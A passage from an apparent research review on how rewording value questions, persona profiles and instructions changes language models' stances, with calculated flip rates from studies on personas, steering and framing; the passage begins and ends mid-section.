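They also reworded the questions. The survey asks respondents how important aspects of their lives are, then names one, such as family. The synonym version replaced "important" with "significant" in the instruction, and the paraphrase began "How important is family to you?" Paraphrases changed the answers more than synonyms did, and combining a paraphrase with a reversed scale changed them most. Larger models were generally more consistent, but all were affected. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the paraphrases, and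 the researchers acknowledge that some may have changed the meaning.

One of their measures is much stricter than a flip rate. They asked each version of a question 25 times and called the result fully robust only if its answers had the same distribution as the original's. A model can fail this test through random sampling alone. If it answers "very important" 90% of the time and "rather important" the other 10%, two batches of 25 answers to the identical question will have the same split only about 19% of the time. A low share of fully robust questions therefore doesn't imply that many stances changed.

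### Changes of intensity and changes of direction

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tried to separate changes in an answer's direction from changes in its intensity. They gave GPT-4o-mini 50 situations in which someone wants advice, and asked whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral toward each of Schwartz's ten values. They kept the situations the same but varied the model's role, the definitions of the values and the answer scale in the prompts. On average, 84.9% of answers matched the most common one on a five-point scale. The figure was 92.3% when they compared only direction. They concluded that the prompt mainly affects how strongly the model endorses a value.

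The figure for direction is informative, but the contrast with intensity partly results from the study's design, because some prompts offered five answers, including "strongly encourage", and others offered only three. A model that strongly favors a value under every prompt would answer "strongly encourage" when that option is available and "encourage" when it isn't. With equal numbers of each type of prompt, its agreement would be 50% on the five-point scale and 100% on direction.

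The study of grammatical rewrites is better evidence for the same conclusion because it kept the scale fixed. In the two larger models it tested, meaning-preserving rewrites shifted the ratings but seldom reversed a clear stance.

Rakshit and colleagues also use the word "paraphrase" in a different sense. To build their dataset, they had GPT-4o rewrite each situation to stress a different value, such as safety or success. These rewrites change the framing, so a model that answers two of them differently is not necessarily inconsistent.

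### Are people sensitive to the same things?

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested whether wording affects models' answers in the same way it affects people's. They took questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and applied five changes known to shift human answers. Two alter the question, by adding a leading phrase such as "Wouldn't you agree" or by switching between "allow" and "forbid". The other three alter the answer options. As a control, the researchers added typing errors or scrambled the letters inside words; earlier research suggests people can read such text without trouble. They collected 50 answers to each version from nine models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

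None of the models reproduced all five human effects, and every model's answers changed significantly in response to at least some of the misspellings. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern. Chat models trained on human feedback were generally less sensitive than their base versions to the changes that influence people, and more sensitive to the misspellings. Model size made no consistent difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

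This study can't provide a human flip rate. Leading questions change the framing, and the researchers measured the average shift over many questions, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. They also took the human pattern from earlier literature instead of giving the altered questions to new participants. People may be able to read scrambled words but still answer a scrambled survey less carefully.

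Even so, it qualifies the reassuring comparison by Moore and colleagues. A model can change its answers about as often as people do, but in response to different things. If a model playing a traditional voter reacts to a misspelling and ignores a loaded word, its flip rate could match that of real voters even though the simulation is unrealistic. A proper comparison would give people and models the same wordings and check whether the same ones change their answers.

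### Models released in 2026

There seems to be no large published test of how often models released in 2026 change their stances when value questions are reworded and no profile is given. The closest is *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, which includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its results for five models, with and without extended reasoning, add up to 6 changed verdicts in 100 comparisons. This figure is rough because the comparisons all draw on the same ten pairs of paraphrases.

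*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 18-item questionnaire covers beliefs, such as whether the world is safe or dangerous, more than values. A reworded version produced nearly the same average scores (r = 0.99), but the models' self-disagreement rates ranged from 5% to 21%.

### A rough baseline

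Several of these results can be compared by the share of answers that differ from the most common answer to the same question. The shares below are ranges calculated from the published counts, because those counts do not show exactly how the answers split.

| Study | What changed | Answers departing from the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Lead-in, ten versions | 2–11% |
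| Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Lead-in, ten versions | 4–19% |
| *The Generation Gap* | Prompt, eight versions | 20–29% (exact option) |
| Kamal and colleagues, value questions | Instruction | 11% (exact option) |
| Rakshit and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Role, definitions and scale | 8% (direction only) |
| *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* | Moral scenario, two versions | 3% |

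The last figure is half the flip rate of 6%, because a flip between two wordings puts one answer on each side. The rows still differ in their questions, models and numbers of versions, so they do not show that newer models answer more consistently. They suggest that a rate of a few percent to about 20% would not be unusual for a model with no profile.

An experimenter should measure a baseline rather than take one from this table, by running the chosen model without a profile on the same questions and wordings. Ideally, this would be done both with and without a neutral option. A model that stays neutral by default may have a flip rate near zero when it can decline to take sides and a high one when it has to choose. Adding a profile could then appear to raise the flip rate relative to the first baseline and lower it relative to the second, even though the answers given with the profile are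 the same.

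## Wording sensitivity measured with a persona in the prompt

When a prompt contains a persona, rewording the question, the profile or the instruction to adopt the persona may change the model's stance. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in separate experiments, but they usually reported standard deviations, variances or shifts in an average rather than how often the stance flipped. These measures need some conversion before they can be compared with a flip rate.

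### Rewording the question

Tosato and colleagues tested both personas and paraphrases in PERSIST, a large study of how consistently open-weight models answer two personality questionnaires. The questionnaires have 71 items in total, such as "Is talkative", which the models rate on a five-point scale. The personas include the default assistant, a Buddhist monk, a teacher and two based on psychiatric diagnoses. Qwen3 235B wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked and improved them.

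The study did not test paraphrases across different personas, however. Its paraphrase results cover only the assistant persona, as the sample sizes in the extended version by Tosato and colleagues confirm. The analysis of smaller models uses 1,349 questions (19 models times 71 items), and the analysis of larger ones uses 284 (four times 71), so each count includes only one persona. To compare personas, the researchers kept the original wording and shuffled the order of the questions 250 times.

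In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, ratings varied more across paraphrases than across shuffled orders. For the 19 smaller models, the conference version reports no significant difference, while the extended version reports that paraphrasing reduced the variation. This comparison with shuffling doesn't show how much variation paraphrasing caused by itself. The models' context also included the earlier questions and answers, so rewording an item could affect both its own rating and later ones.

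For models with over 400 billion parameters, the standard deviations exceeded 0.3 points even when only the order changed. As with other rating scales, the standard deviation doesn't determine the flip rate. A deviation of 0.3 could mean that 10% of an item's ratings moved from 4 to 3, which is a flip to neutral, or from 4 to 5, which is not a flip.

Under shuffling, the monk's ratings varied less than the assistant's, and those of a persona with schizophrenia varied more. Tosato and colleagues conclude that prompts for "misaligned" personas tend to increase variability. The evidence for this is weak, because the antisocial persona's variability did not differ significantly from the assistant's (p = 0.26). The monk's ratings may have varied less partly because that persona scored low on traits such as narcissism, and ratings near the bottom of a scale have less room to vary.

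*Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, by Hyland, Newsham and Prince, measured values instead of personality, using GPT-4o-mini and a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire that scores 19 narrow values. The original items use "him" or "her" to match the respondent's gender, and the researchers compared both versions with gender-neutral wording. Feminine wording significantly changed 8 of the 19 scores, and masculine wording changed 5. Switching to GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changed 8.

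Those counts partly reflect the sample size. With 300 runs of each version, a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.14 points on the six-point scale for a typical value, was enough to count as significant. Gendered wording had its largest effect on dominance, one of two forms of power in the questionnaire, where masculine wording shifted the score by about 0.9 standard deviations.

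The same study tested value personas. A forward prompt described someone with three traits typical of a value, such as freedom, creativity and independence for self-direction, and a reverse prompt used opposite traits. Every forward prompt raised the score for its value compared with a "neutral individual", and every reverse prompt lowered it. The smallest shift was about 1.6 standard deviations, so the personas had more influence than the pronouns. But Hyland and colleagues tested the pronouns only with a generic prompt about the personality that the model's creators had intended, so their results can't show whether a value persona makes the pronouns matter less. A pronoun may also give the persona a gender, in which case the two versions are not strict paraphrases.

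How the researchers presented the questionnaire affected the answers more than its pronouns did. With the same wording, the average score for societal security rose from 1.7 to 4.3 when they asked the items in a single conversation instead of one at a time. This is another reason to start a new conversation for every question.

Earlier conversation affects models that are playing characters, too. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), models played fictional characters or real people, discussed various topics and answered a Schwartz questionnaire. The researchers measured rank-order stability by correlating the personas' scores after one topic with their scores after another. Every model was less stable than people are. Applied to paraphrases, the same measure would show whether rewording a question changes which personas hold a value most strongly. It would not detect a wording that moved all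 the personas toward support by the same amount, even if many of them switched from opposing to supporting.

### Rewording the profile

The clearest test of reworded value profiles is *Moral Priming* (Kwakernaak, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. Its 32 voter profiles cover every combination of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), including none of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote five first-person versions of each profile in Dutch, giving 160 voters. In English translation, one version of the authority profile begins, "I place great value on order and tradition." Four models then answered "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" on behalf of each voter to the 30 political statements in StemWijzer, a Dutch voting guide.

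Kwakernaak scored the answers as 1, 0 and −1 and calculated the variance σ² across the five versions of a profile, averaged over statements. This variance puts limits on the flip rate. Take all the pairs of versions of the same profile. Let d₁ be the share in which one answer is neutral and the other takes a side, and d₂ the share in which one agrees and the other disagrees. The first kind of pair has a squared difference of 1 and the second has 4. With five versions, the average squared difference is 2.5 times the variance, so

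d₁ + 4d₂ = 2.5σ²

The flip rate is d₁ + d₂. If every flip is a full reversal, the rate is a quarter of 2.5σ². It is higher if many flips involve neutral answers, but a model that rarely gives neutral answers can't have many such flips, because one neutral answer among five versions affects at most four of the ten pairs. Applying this limit to the published counts of neutral answers gives the ranges below.

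| Model | Average variance | Neutral answers | Full reversals (share of pairs) | All flips (share of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.118 | 35% | 0–7% | 7–30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.170 | 21% | 0–11% | 11–42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.195 | 14% | 5–12% | 12–33% |
| Grok 4 | 0.251 | 10% | 11–16% | 16–31% |

Grok 4 therefore reversed its position more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Claude could have flipped about as often overall, because it gave more than three times as many neutral answers. The thesis ranks the models by variance rather than flip rate, so a move to neutral counts much less than a reversal. That may be reasonable for a voting guide.

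Some of these flips could be random. Each model answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so the results don't show how often an answer would change if the same version were repeated. The five versions may also differ in more than wording, because Claude 3.5 Haiku generated them separately from the same list of foundations. One might stress respect for leaders and another the duties of citizens, which could justify different answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have had an advantage because a model from its own family wrote the profiles.

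The variance depended on the foundation in the profile. Averaged over the four models, it was 0.055 for profiles that expressed only care, 0.207 for purity and 0.243 for loyalty. The differences between care and the other two were statistically significant, though with only four models this is tentative. A plausible reason is that caring about vulnerable people implies a position on many of the statements, whereas loyalty to one's group often leaves the answer open, so small differences between versions of the loyalty profile could determine the answer. The number of foundations in a profile had no significant effect on the variance in any of the models.

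Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared the effect of rewording a persona with that of replacing it. They gave seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the instruction "You are a" followed by one of 162 personas, such as a religious believer, a conservative or Fidel Castro. As a control, they used "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4. Each model completed questionnaires on seven attitudes, including traditionalism, altruism and support for free speech.

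The paraphrases of "helpful assistant" produced significantly different answers in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and attitude, and the 162 personas did so in 44. These counts show how often the researchers could detect an effect, not how large it was. The scores for the 162 personas were more spread out in every combination, while those for the paraphrases stayed close to the score with no persona. Some of the paraphrases' effect may also come from changes in meaning, since "fruitful facilitator", the paraphrase in the paper's title, does not mean quite the same thing as "helpful assistant".

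This kind of control would also be useful for value profiles. If an experimenter writes several versions of the tradition profile and the freedom profile, the variation in answers among versions of each profile shows how large a difference between the two could come from wording alone.

Rewording a persona can also turn an answer into a refusal. Averaged over all tasks, Gemma 7B refused 28.7% of prompts when the persona was a "black person" and 3.0% when it was an "african-american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse when the persona was a "homosexual person" as when it was a "gay person". Luz de Araujo and Roth acknowledge that the first two labels do not strictly describe the same group. But that difference in meaning is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

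Two wordings of a profile that seem equally effective at the start of a conversation may differ later. *Stable Personas* (2026) presents personas in text, paraphrased and scale-based formats, and tracks them from the 6th to the 18th turn of a conversation. The models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed, but observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell by 4.0 points with the text format, 3.7 with the paraphrased format and 2.7 with the scale-based one. For moderate personas, ratings fell most with the paraphrased format.

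### Rewording the instruction

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented personas. Most of the descriptions, such as "a historian from Ankara" who studies Turkish journalism, give occupations and interests rather than values. To check robustness, the researchers replaced the instruction with three alternatives for 20,000 of the personas, keeping the 62 statements and the persona descriptions the same.

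The table compares how far a model's political position shifts, on average across the three alternatives, with how far a typical persona is from the average of all personas under the original instruction. Both are distances on the test's two-dimensional chart, whose axes run from −10 to 10.

| Model | Shift from rewording the instruction | Typical distance of a persona from the average |
|---|---|---|
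| Mistral 7B | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.35 | 1.28 |

For Mistral 7B, changing the instruction shifted the whole population of personas as far as a typical persona is from the average. For the other models, the shift was between about a quarter and three fifths of that distance. Larger models did not consistently shift less. Llama 3.1 70B shifted more than its 8B version, although its personas were also slightly less spread out.

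Adding the explicit political label "right-authoritarian" to the persona descriptions moved the average for Llama 3.1 70B by 4.7 points on the economic axis and 7.2 on the social axis, while rewording the instruction moved it by only 0.4 and 0.5. For Mistral 7B, however, adding "left-libertarian" moved the average on the social axis by 1.25 points, less than the 1.51 points from rewording the instruction.

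Two of the three alternatives change more than the wording. The original tells the model to respond from the persona's perspective, while one alternative asks it to determine which position the persona "would most likely take", which is closer to forecasting than to role-play. Another begins with "You are" and moves the persona description to the front. The published scores combine all three alternatives, so they don't show how much a strict paraphrase would have changed the results.

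Changing the order of the answer options had less effect on most of the larger models' positions than changing the instruction did. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average shift was 0.09 from reordering the options and 0.73 from changing the instruction. Kamal and colleagues found that option order changes far more answers than rewording does, but they measured changes in individual answers rather than in overall position. Agreement moves a respondent to the left on some of the test's statements and to the right on others, so if a model favors whichever option comes first, many of its answers may change while the effects on its overall position partly cancel out. Averaging over 20,000 personas can also hide changed answers, since one persona may move left while another moves right.

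*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* criticizes earlier work on value-based prompts for relying on one guidance instruction, and tests how sensitive its own results are to that instruction. Its main measure is the error in a country's average answer, where opposite changes in individual personas' answers could cancel out. Such cancellation would be acceptable for survey researchers estimating a national average, which is often what they need, but not for an assistant that follows one person's values.

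Bernardelle and colleagues also cite Wright and colleagues (2024), who used the same political test with several models and prompts. Wright and colleagues report that demographic details in a persona can significantly affect a model's measured position, and that this position can differ between multiple-choice and open-ended answers.

### The results side by side

The table lists the main experiments by the text that changed.

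| Study | Models | Persona | Text changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosato and colleagues | 23 open-weight models | Default assistant | Question, 100 paraphrases | Standard deviation of ratings, compared with shuffling | Higher in the four models of 50 billion parameters or more; no significant difference in the rest |
| Tosato and colleagues | Open-weight models | Monk, teacher, two clinical personas | Order of questions only | Standard deviation, compared with the assistant | Lower for the monk, higher for the persona with schizophrenia |
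| Hyland and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Generic | Pronouns in the question | Significant changes in 19 value scores | 8 with feminine wording, 5 with masculine |
| Kwakernaak | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, Grok 4 | Voters with moral values | Profile, five versions | Variance of answers scored −1, 0 or 1 | 0.118 to 0.251 |
| Luz de Araujo and Roth | Seven models, including GPT-4 | Helpful assistant | Persona label, 30 wordings | Significant differences in attitude answers | 35 of 49 combinations |
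| Bernardelle and colleagues | Seven open-weight models | 20,000 invented people | Instruction, three alternatives | Shift in average political position | 0.29 to 1.57 points |

### The missing flip rate

None of the experiments in the table reports how often a model changes its stance when a value question is reworded and the value profile stays the same. Tosato and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the default persona. Kwakernaak used moral profiles and recorded stances, but reworded the profiles instead of the questions. The ranges calculated from the thesis are the closest to a flip rate for models steered with values. For reworded questions, they may be too high, because a profile is longer and leaves more room for accidental changes of meaning, or too low, because the question states the issue directly.

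Huang, Padó and Weeber had models answer as a voter and counted how often grammatical rewrites flipped the answers. But the voter had no stated values, so the models' own leanings probably determined most of the answers.

Some researchers have collected answers from a crossed design without calculating a flip rate. Luz de Araujo and Roth gave every persona 31 paraphrases of the prompt for each attitude item, then averaged the scores to make them more reliable. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues did much the same with five wordings of each value conflict. Helm and Priebe did analyze how wording affected the answers of their invented shoppers, but they asked about interest in shoes rather than values.

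Luz de Araujo and Roth have released the models' outputs, which could provide a first estimate of wording sensitivity. For example, someone could take a conservative persona and an item on traditionalism, and count how many of the 31 prompts produced an answer on the less common side. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling should not add to the count. The estimate would cover only models from 2024 or earlier and personas defined mostly by a label. Someone would also need to check whether the paraphrases reworded the items or only the instructions around them.

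A flip rate measured without a profile can't replace one measured with a profile. Suppose a model opposes euthanasia 95% of the time by default, and a personal-freedom profile lowers this to 55%. The profile has shifted the answers in the intended direction, but they are now close to an even split, which makes flips more likely. A tradition profile could move another model from 55% to 95% and make flips rarer, so the same questions and paraphrases could produce very different flip rates under the two profiles.

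## Whether stronger steering makes answers less sensitive to wording

A stronger prompt can move a language model's answers toward an even split between two stances, where flips are most common, or away from that split. The simple model below helps predict which will happen. It is only an illustration, because no published study seems to have fitted it to a steered language model.

### An illustrative model

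Take one question and one profile. Under wording j, let xⱼ be the language model's preference for "support" over "oppose", measured as the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. A positive value means support and a negative value means oppose. Then

xⱼ = m + eⱼ

Here m is the margin, the average preference over all wordings, and eⱼ is the extra push from wording j. If these pushes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the share of wordings that get the less common stance is

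minority share = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A profile adds a push of its own to the margin. Suppose a model leans toward supporting euthanasia by default, with m = 1 and σ = 1, and a tradition profile pushes it toward opposing.

| Push from the profile | Margin | Wordings on the minority side | Pairs of wordings that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
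| None | +1 | 16% | 27% |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −2 | −1 | 16% | 27% |
| −3 | −2 | 2% | 4% |

Moderate steering against the default stance therefore raises the flip rate before strong steering lowers it. A push of −2 reverses the usual stance but leaves the flip rate the same as with no profile. Flips become rarer than that only when the push is more than twice the default margin. A personal-freedom profile pushes this model further toward its default stance, so a push of just +1 raises the margin to +2 and lowers the minority share to 2%.

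Averaging over questions can hide this pattern or exaggerate it. If half the questions have a default margin of +1 and half have −1, a push of −1 moves the first half to 0, an even split, and the other half to −2, so the average minority share rises from 16% to 26%. If most default margins are already close to zero, almost any push in a consistent direction lowers the average minority share. Experimenters should therefore report flip rates separately for questions where the profile agrees with the model's default and questions where it conflicts.

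A neutral option adds two more places where flips can occur. Suppose the model stays neutral whenever x is between −1.5 and +1.5. With a margin of zero and σ = 1, it is neutral under 87% of wordings. A push of −1.5 makes it neutral under half of wordings and opposed under the other half, and a push of −4 makes it opposed under 99%. Sensitivity to wording can therefore rise and fall in the same way for a model that declines to take sides by default.

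### Where the model fails

The prediction that strong steering removes flips depends on the profile being relevant to the question. A tradition profile gives little reason to support or oppose nuclear energy, and adding "without exception" doesn't change that. The profile could even make flips more likely by shrinking the margin. If the model's usual view on nuclear energy is part of its role as an assistant, telling it to answer as someone else may weaken that view without replacing it.

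Steering can also change σ. The minority share depends only on the ratio of the margin to σ, so if a push of −3 also doubles σ, the share is 16%, the same as with no profile. This could easily happen if a religious profile makes the model react to the word "suicide" when it would otherwise treat "assisted suicide" and "assisted dying" alike. Helm and Priebe's results for invented shoppers suggest that such differences are common, since more than half the variance due to wording was specific to each persona in the models where they could estimate it.

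Both assumptions can be tested when the language model's option probabilities are available. At each steering strength, an experimenter can calculate x for half of the wordings, use its mean and standard deviation as m and σ, and predict the minority share for the other half. If the assumptions hold, flips should be most common at the strength where the average answer switches from one option to the other. If σ grows as the prompt becomes more insistent, the extra insistence may not make answers less sensitive to wording.

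### Wording effects inside the network

The illustrative model takes σ as given. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain why two prompts with the same meaning produce different probabilities at all. They looked at the hidden state, the set of activations at the last position of the prompt, and treated the rest of the network as a function that turns it into a probability for the next token. If two prompts have hidden states that differ by Δh, then to a first approximation

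|Δ log π| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖

where Δ log π is the change in the log probability of a given answer, g is its gradient (how fast the log probability changes as the hidden state changes), and the double bars mean the length of a vector. A margin is built from differences between two log probabilities, so the same reasoning extends to it. If G is the gradient of the preference x, a rewording can't flip the stance as long as |x| is greater than ‖G‖ · ‖Δh‖, within the limits of the approximation. A stronger profile could prevent flips by increasing x, or by bringing the hidden states for different wordings closer together.

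Liu and Chu measured these quantities in models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and mostly multiple-choice factual questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between hidden states grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the product from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moves images of the same class closer together as it processes them, and conclude that language models move prompts with the same meaning further apart.

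The distances in that comparison are on different scales. The researchers rescaled the image classifier's features to a length of one before measuring distances, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 therefore reflects the length of the hidden states as well as their direction. The bound can also be very loose. In 3,000 dimensions, a change in a random direction would typically produce only about 1.5% of the maximum effect the bound allows.

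Their intervention is better evidence. Setting the difference between the hidden states to zero at a chosen layer consistently reduced sensitivity to wording. Some reduction is expected because later layers then receive more similar input, but the result confirms that the difference has a causal role. None of the tests included a value profile. Repeating the measurements at several steering strengths would show whether a stronger profile increases the margin or reduces the distance.

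They also found that in all but two of the GPT-2 models, the choice of template (the text around the question) accounted for more of the variation in the answer's score than the choice of question did. These models are small and several are old, but if the same holds for larger ones, rewording the instruction could matter more than rewording the question.

### Weakly held stances

If the illustrative model is right, steering should reverse a stance more easily where the default margin is small. *PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested something close to this with 12 models and 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test. The study asked each model for a free-text opinion on each statement, then asked again with a supporting argument and with a counterargument, both phrased as rhetorical questions. It counted a stance as stable if neither argument changed it. This tests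 persuasion, not paraphrasing, so a change of stance could be a reasonable response.

In left-leaning models, 52% of the stances were unstable. Models also tended to be undecided on the unstable stances. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each plain statement and measured how much their meanings differed. Given one stable and one unstable stance, this measure picked out the unstable one up to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the instability may instead come from a tendency to agree with any statement. The counterarguments negate the original statement, so a model that agreed with both would appear to change its stance.

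The researchers then added a short instruction to answer as a left-leaning or a right-leaning person. They report that the personas rarely overturned stable stances, and that models followed the instruction more readily where their stance was unstable. For Llama 2 13B, 95% of topics never had a stable stance on both sides. This figure is not clear evidence of strong resistance to steering, because it includes topics on which the persona reversed the answer but the model dropped the new stance when given an argument against it. For example, a model might defend a left-wing position by default, take a right-wing position under the right-leaning persona, and then abandon that new position when challenged. In terms of margins, moderate steering against the default should produce this pattern. The published percentages don't separate such cases from those in which the persona had no effect.

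*PReSS* supports the idea that unstable stances are easier to move. It can't show whether stronger steering would have made the new stances stable, because the researchers deliberately kept both persona instructions short.

### Assigned values and reworded instructions

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of much larger models, appears to show a large benefit from steering. The researchers collected 3,000 situations from Reddit in which people asked for advice and turned them into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that express different Schwartz values. They also gave the models a standard 40-item values questionnaire. For each task, five language models rewrote the instruction, and the researchers measured how much the scores varied across the five versions.

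| Task | Assigned value | Variation across instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well 40 short descriptions fit | None | 9.3% |
| Choose an action | None | 2.5% |
| Choose the action that best reflects a value | Named in the prompt | 1.8% |
| Choose as a person who strongly holds a value | Adopted as a persona | 1.7% |

The variation is 9.3% when a model fills in the questionnaire, 2.5% when it answers the multiple-choice questions with no assigned value, and 1.7% when it adopts a value. Changing the task thus accounts for 6.8 points of the 7.6-point drop, and steering for at most 0.8.

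The questionnaire might vary more because it has only about four items for each value, whereas the other tasks average over thousands of questions, so individual changes are more likely to cancel out. Another possible reason is that its rewritten instructions changed more than the wording. One asked how closely each description matched the model's own "personality", while another told the model to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state. The answer scale also changed, with the third of six options going from "a little like me" to "somewhat aligned with my approach".

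The remaining 0.8 points are also hard to interpret, because each figure is a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the means are very different. Without an assigned value, the score is the share of all choices that went to each value, which averages 10% across the ten values, so a variation of 2.5% is about a quarter of a percentage point. With an assigned value, the score is the share of questions on which the model chose the matching action. That share was above 80%, so a variation of 1.7% is about one and a half percentage points, which means the steered score varied more in absolute terms. The steered tasks also used only four of the ten models.

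None of the figures measures the flip rate, which is how often individual answers change from one instruction to another. A model could choose the matching action on 88% of questions under each of two instructions but miss different questions each time, so that as many as 24% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Huang, Qin and colleagues have released their raw results, so someone could calculate the flip rate.

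### Persona detail and intensity

Other researchers have varied how detailed or extreme a persona is, but they mostly measured variation between identical runs. This variation, the noise floor, is relevant here because a larger margin should reduce it as well.

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed content from five personas written by a language model to make a shorter version of each. DeepSeek V3 then completed a 120-item personality test 300 times with each version. For all five personas, the distance between each result and the persona's average varied less with the fuller profile. For one persona, the coefficient of variation of these distances fell from 0.34 with the shorter profile to 0.25 with the fuller one.

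This measure is less informative than it appears because it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is normally scaled by the spread of the data. If the researchers scaled each version by its own spread, doubling all the deviations from the average would leave the distances unchanged. Their second test gives clearer support. They mixed the results from two personas and had an algorithm sort them into two groups. With the short profiles of the least distinct pair, the groups matched the personas hardly better than chance (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect). With the fuller profiles, the score was 0.92. The two personas' average results moved somewhat further apart, but the researchers attribute most of the improvement to less scatter within each persona. For other pairs, the short profiles already separated the personas, so extra detail made little difference.

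In December 2025, *Stable Personas* gave seven models a persona with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and had them complete a self-report scale from 0 to 36 in 50 separate runs of each condition.

| Persona | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 4.45 |
| Low | 1.2 | 1.51 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 3.99 |
| High | 29.0 | 2.59 |

The extreme personas gave steadier scores than the moderate one, which is consistent with the margin model. However, a score of 1.2 is almost at the bottom of the scale, where scores have little room to vary. The standard deviations also combine runs from all seven models, so part of the spread comes from differences between models. For example, average scores for the moderate persona ranged from 15.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 22.1 for gpt-oss.

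The study's three versions of each persona prompt also provide some evidence about the effect of rewording the profile. For the moderate persona, the average score was 21.1 with the original text, 19.3 with a paraphrase and 15.1 when the prompt expressed the same traits as ratings. For the high-intensity persona, the averages were 28.2, 28.6 and 30.1. Paraphrasing shifted the moderate persona's average by 1.8 points and the high-intensity persona's by only 0.4. According to the paper, prompt version explained less than 1% of the variance. That figure probably understates the effect, because the statistical model assumed that each version shifted every persona's score by the same amount, whereas the ratings version lowered the moderate persona's average and raised the high-intensity persona's.

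This is the closest published evidence that a more extreme profile makes a model less sensitive to wording. But the personas describe symptoms, not values, and the questions stayed the same. Personas also don't always make a model's answers more stable; one counterexample is the persona with schizophrenia in the study by Tosato and colleagues.

### Paraphrases, framing and an appeal to values

*Framing Matters* includes the largest set of paraphrase flip rates for value-laden decisions and tests whether an appeal to values makes decisions steadier. Its dataset, FRAGILE, has 24,070 two-way choices taken from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Language models rewrote them in three ways meant to preserve the facts. The first stressed a Schwartz value in the description of the situation, the second made the consequences of an option seem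 near or distant, and the third described an option more vividly. Each change favored the option the tested model had originally rejected.

As a baseline, the researchers used back-translated paraphrases with no intended change of framing. Each decision was the majority of ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, first for framing and then for paraphrases.

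| Model | Value emphasis | Time horizon | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% / 18.0% | 30.2% / 23.3% | 17.4% / 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 8.6% / 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% / 21.5% | 37.9% / 19.8% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Paraphrasing alone changed 11% to 23% of decisions on average, and 42% of Llama's decisions on one set of triage cases. Vivid descriptions had no more effect than paraphrases. Some of these changes were random, since a close decision can change between two batches of ten answers to the same prompt. Back-translation may also have altered the meaning of some cases.

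The researchers separated flips by whether the answers shifted a lot or a little, with the dividing line at 15 percentage points under the paper's main formula. Small shifts accounted for 78% to 95% of Llama's flips between paraphrases, so many of its decisions must have been close to a tie. In Mistral and Qwen, most flips came with large shifts. A slightly larger margin would prevent many of Llama's flips but fewer of Mistral's and Qwen's.

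The researchers next tried to make the models resist framing. Instructing them to evaluate the options objectively and asking them to reason step by step both raised the flip rate. The researchers then developed VALIGN, a method with three parts.

- A text anchor in the system prompt tells the model to step back from how the situation is presented and let its "core values" guide it.
- Value steering adds a vector w to the hidden state. The researchers obtained w by asking the model which values it bases its decisions on and recording its activations.
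- A projection removes the four directions in which the hidden state changes most when the researchers vary vividness and time horizon.

If h is the original hidden state, α the strength of the steering and v₁ to v₄ the four directions, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + αw − Σᵢ [(h + αw) · vᵢ] vᵢ

The researchers also tested an appeal to values alone, without changing the activations. The table gives the overall flip rates for framing changes.

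| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
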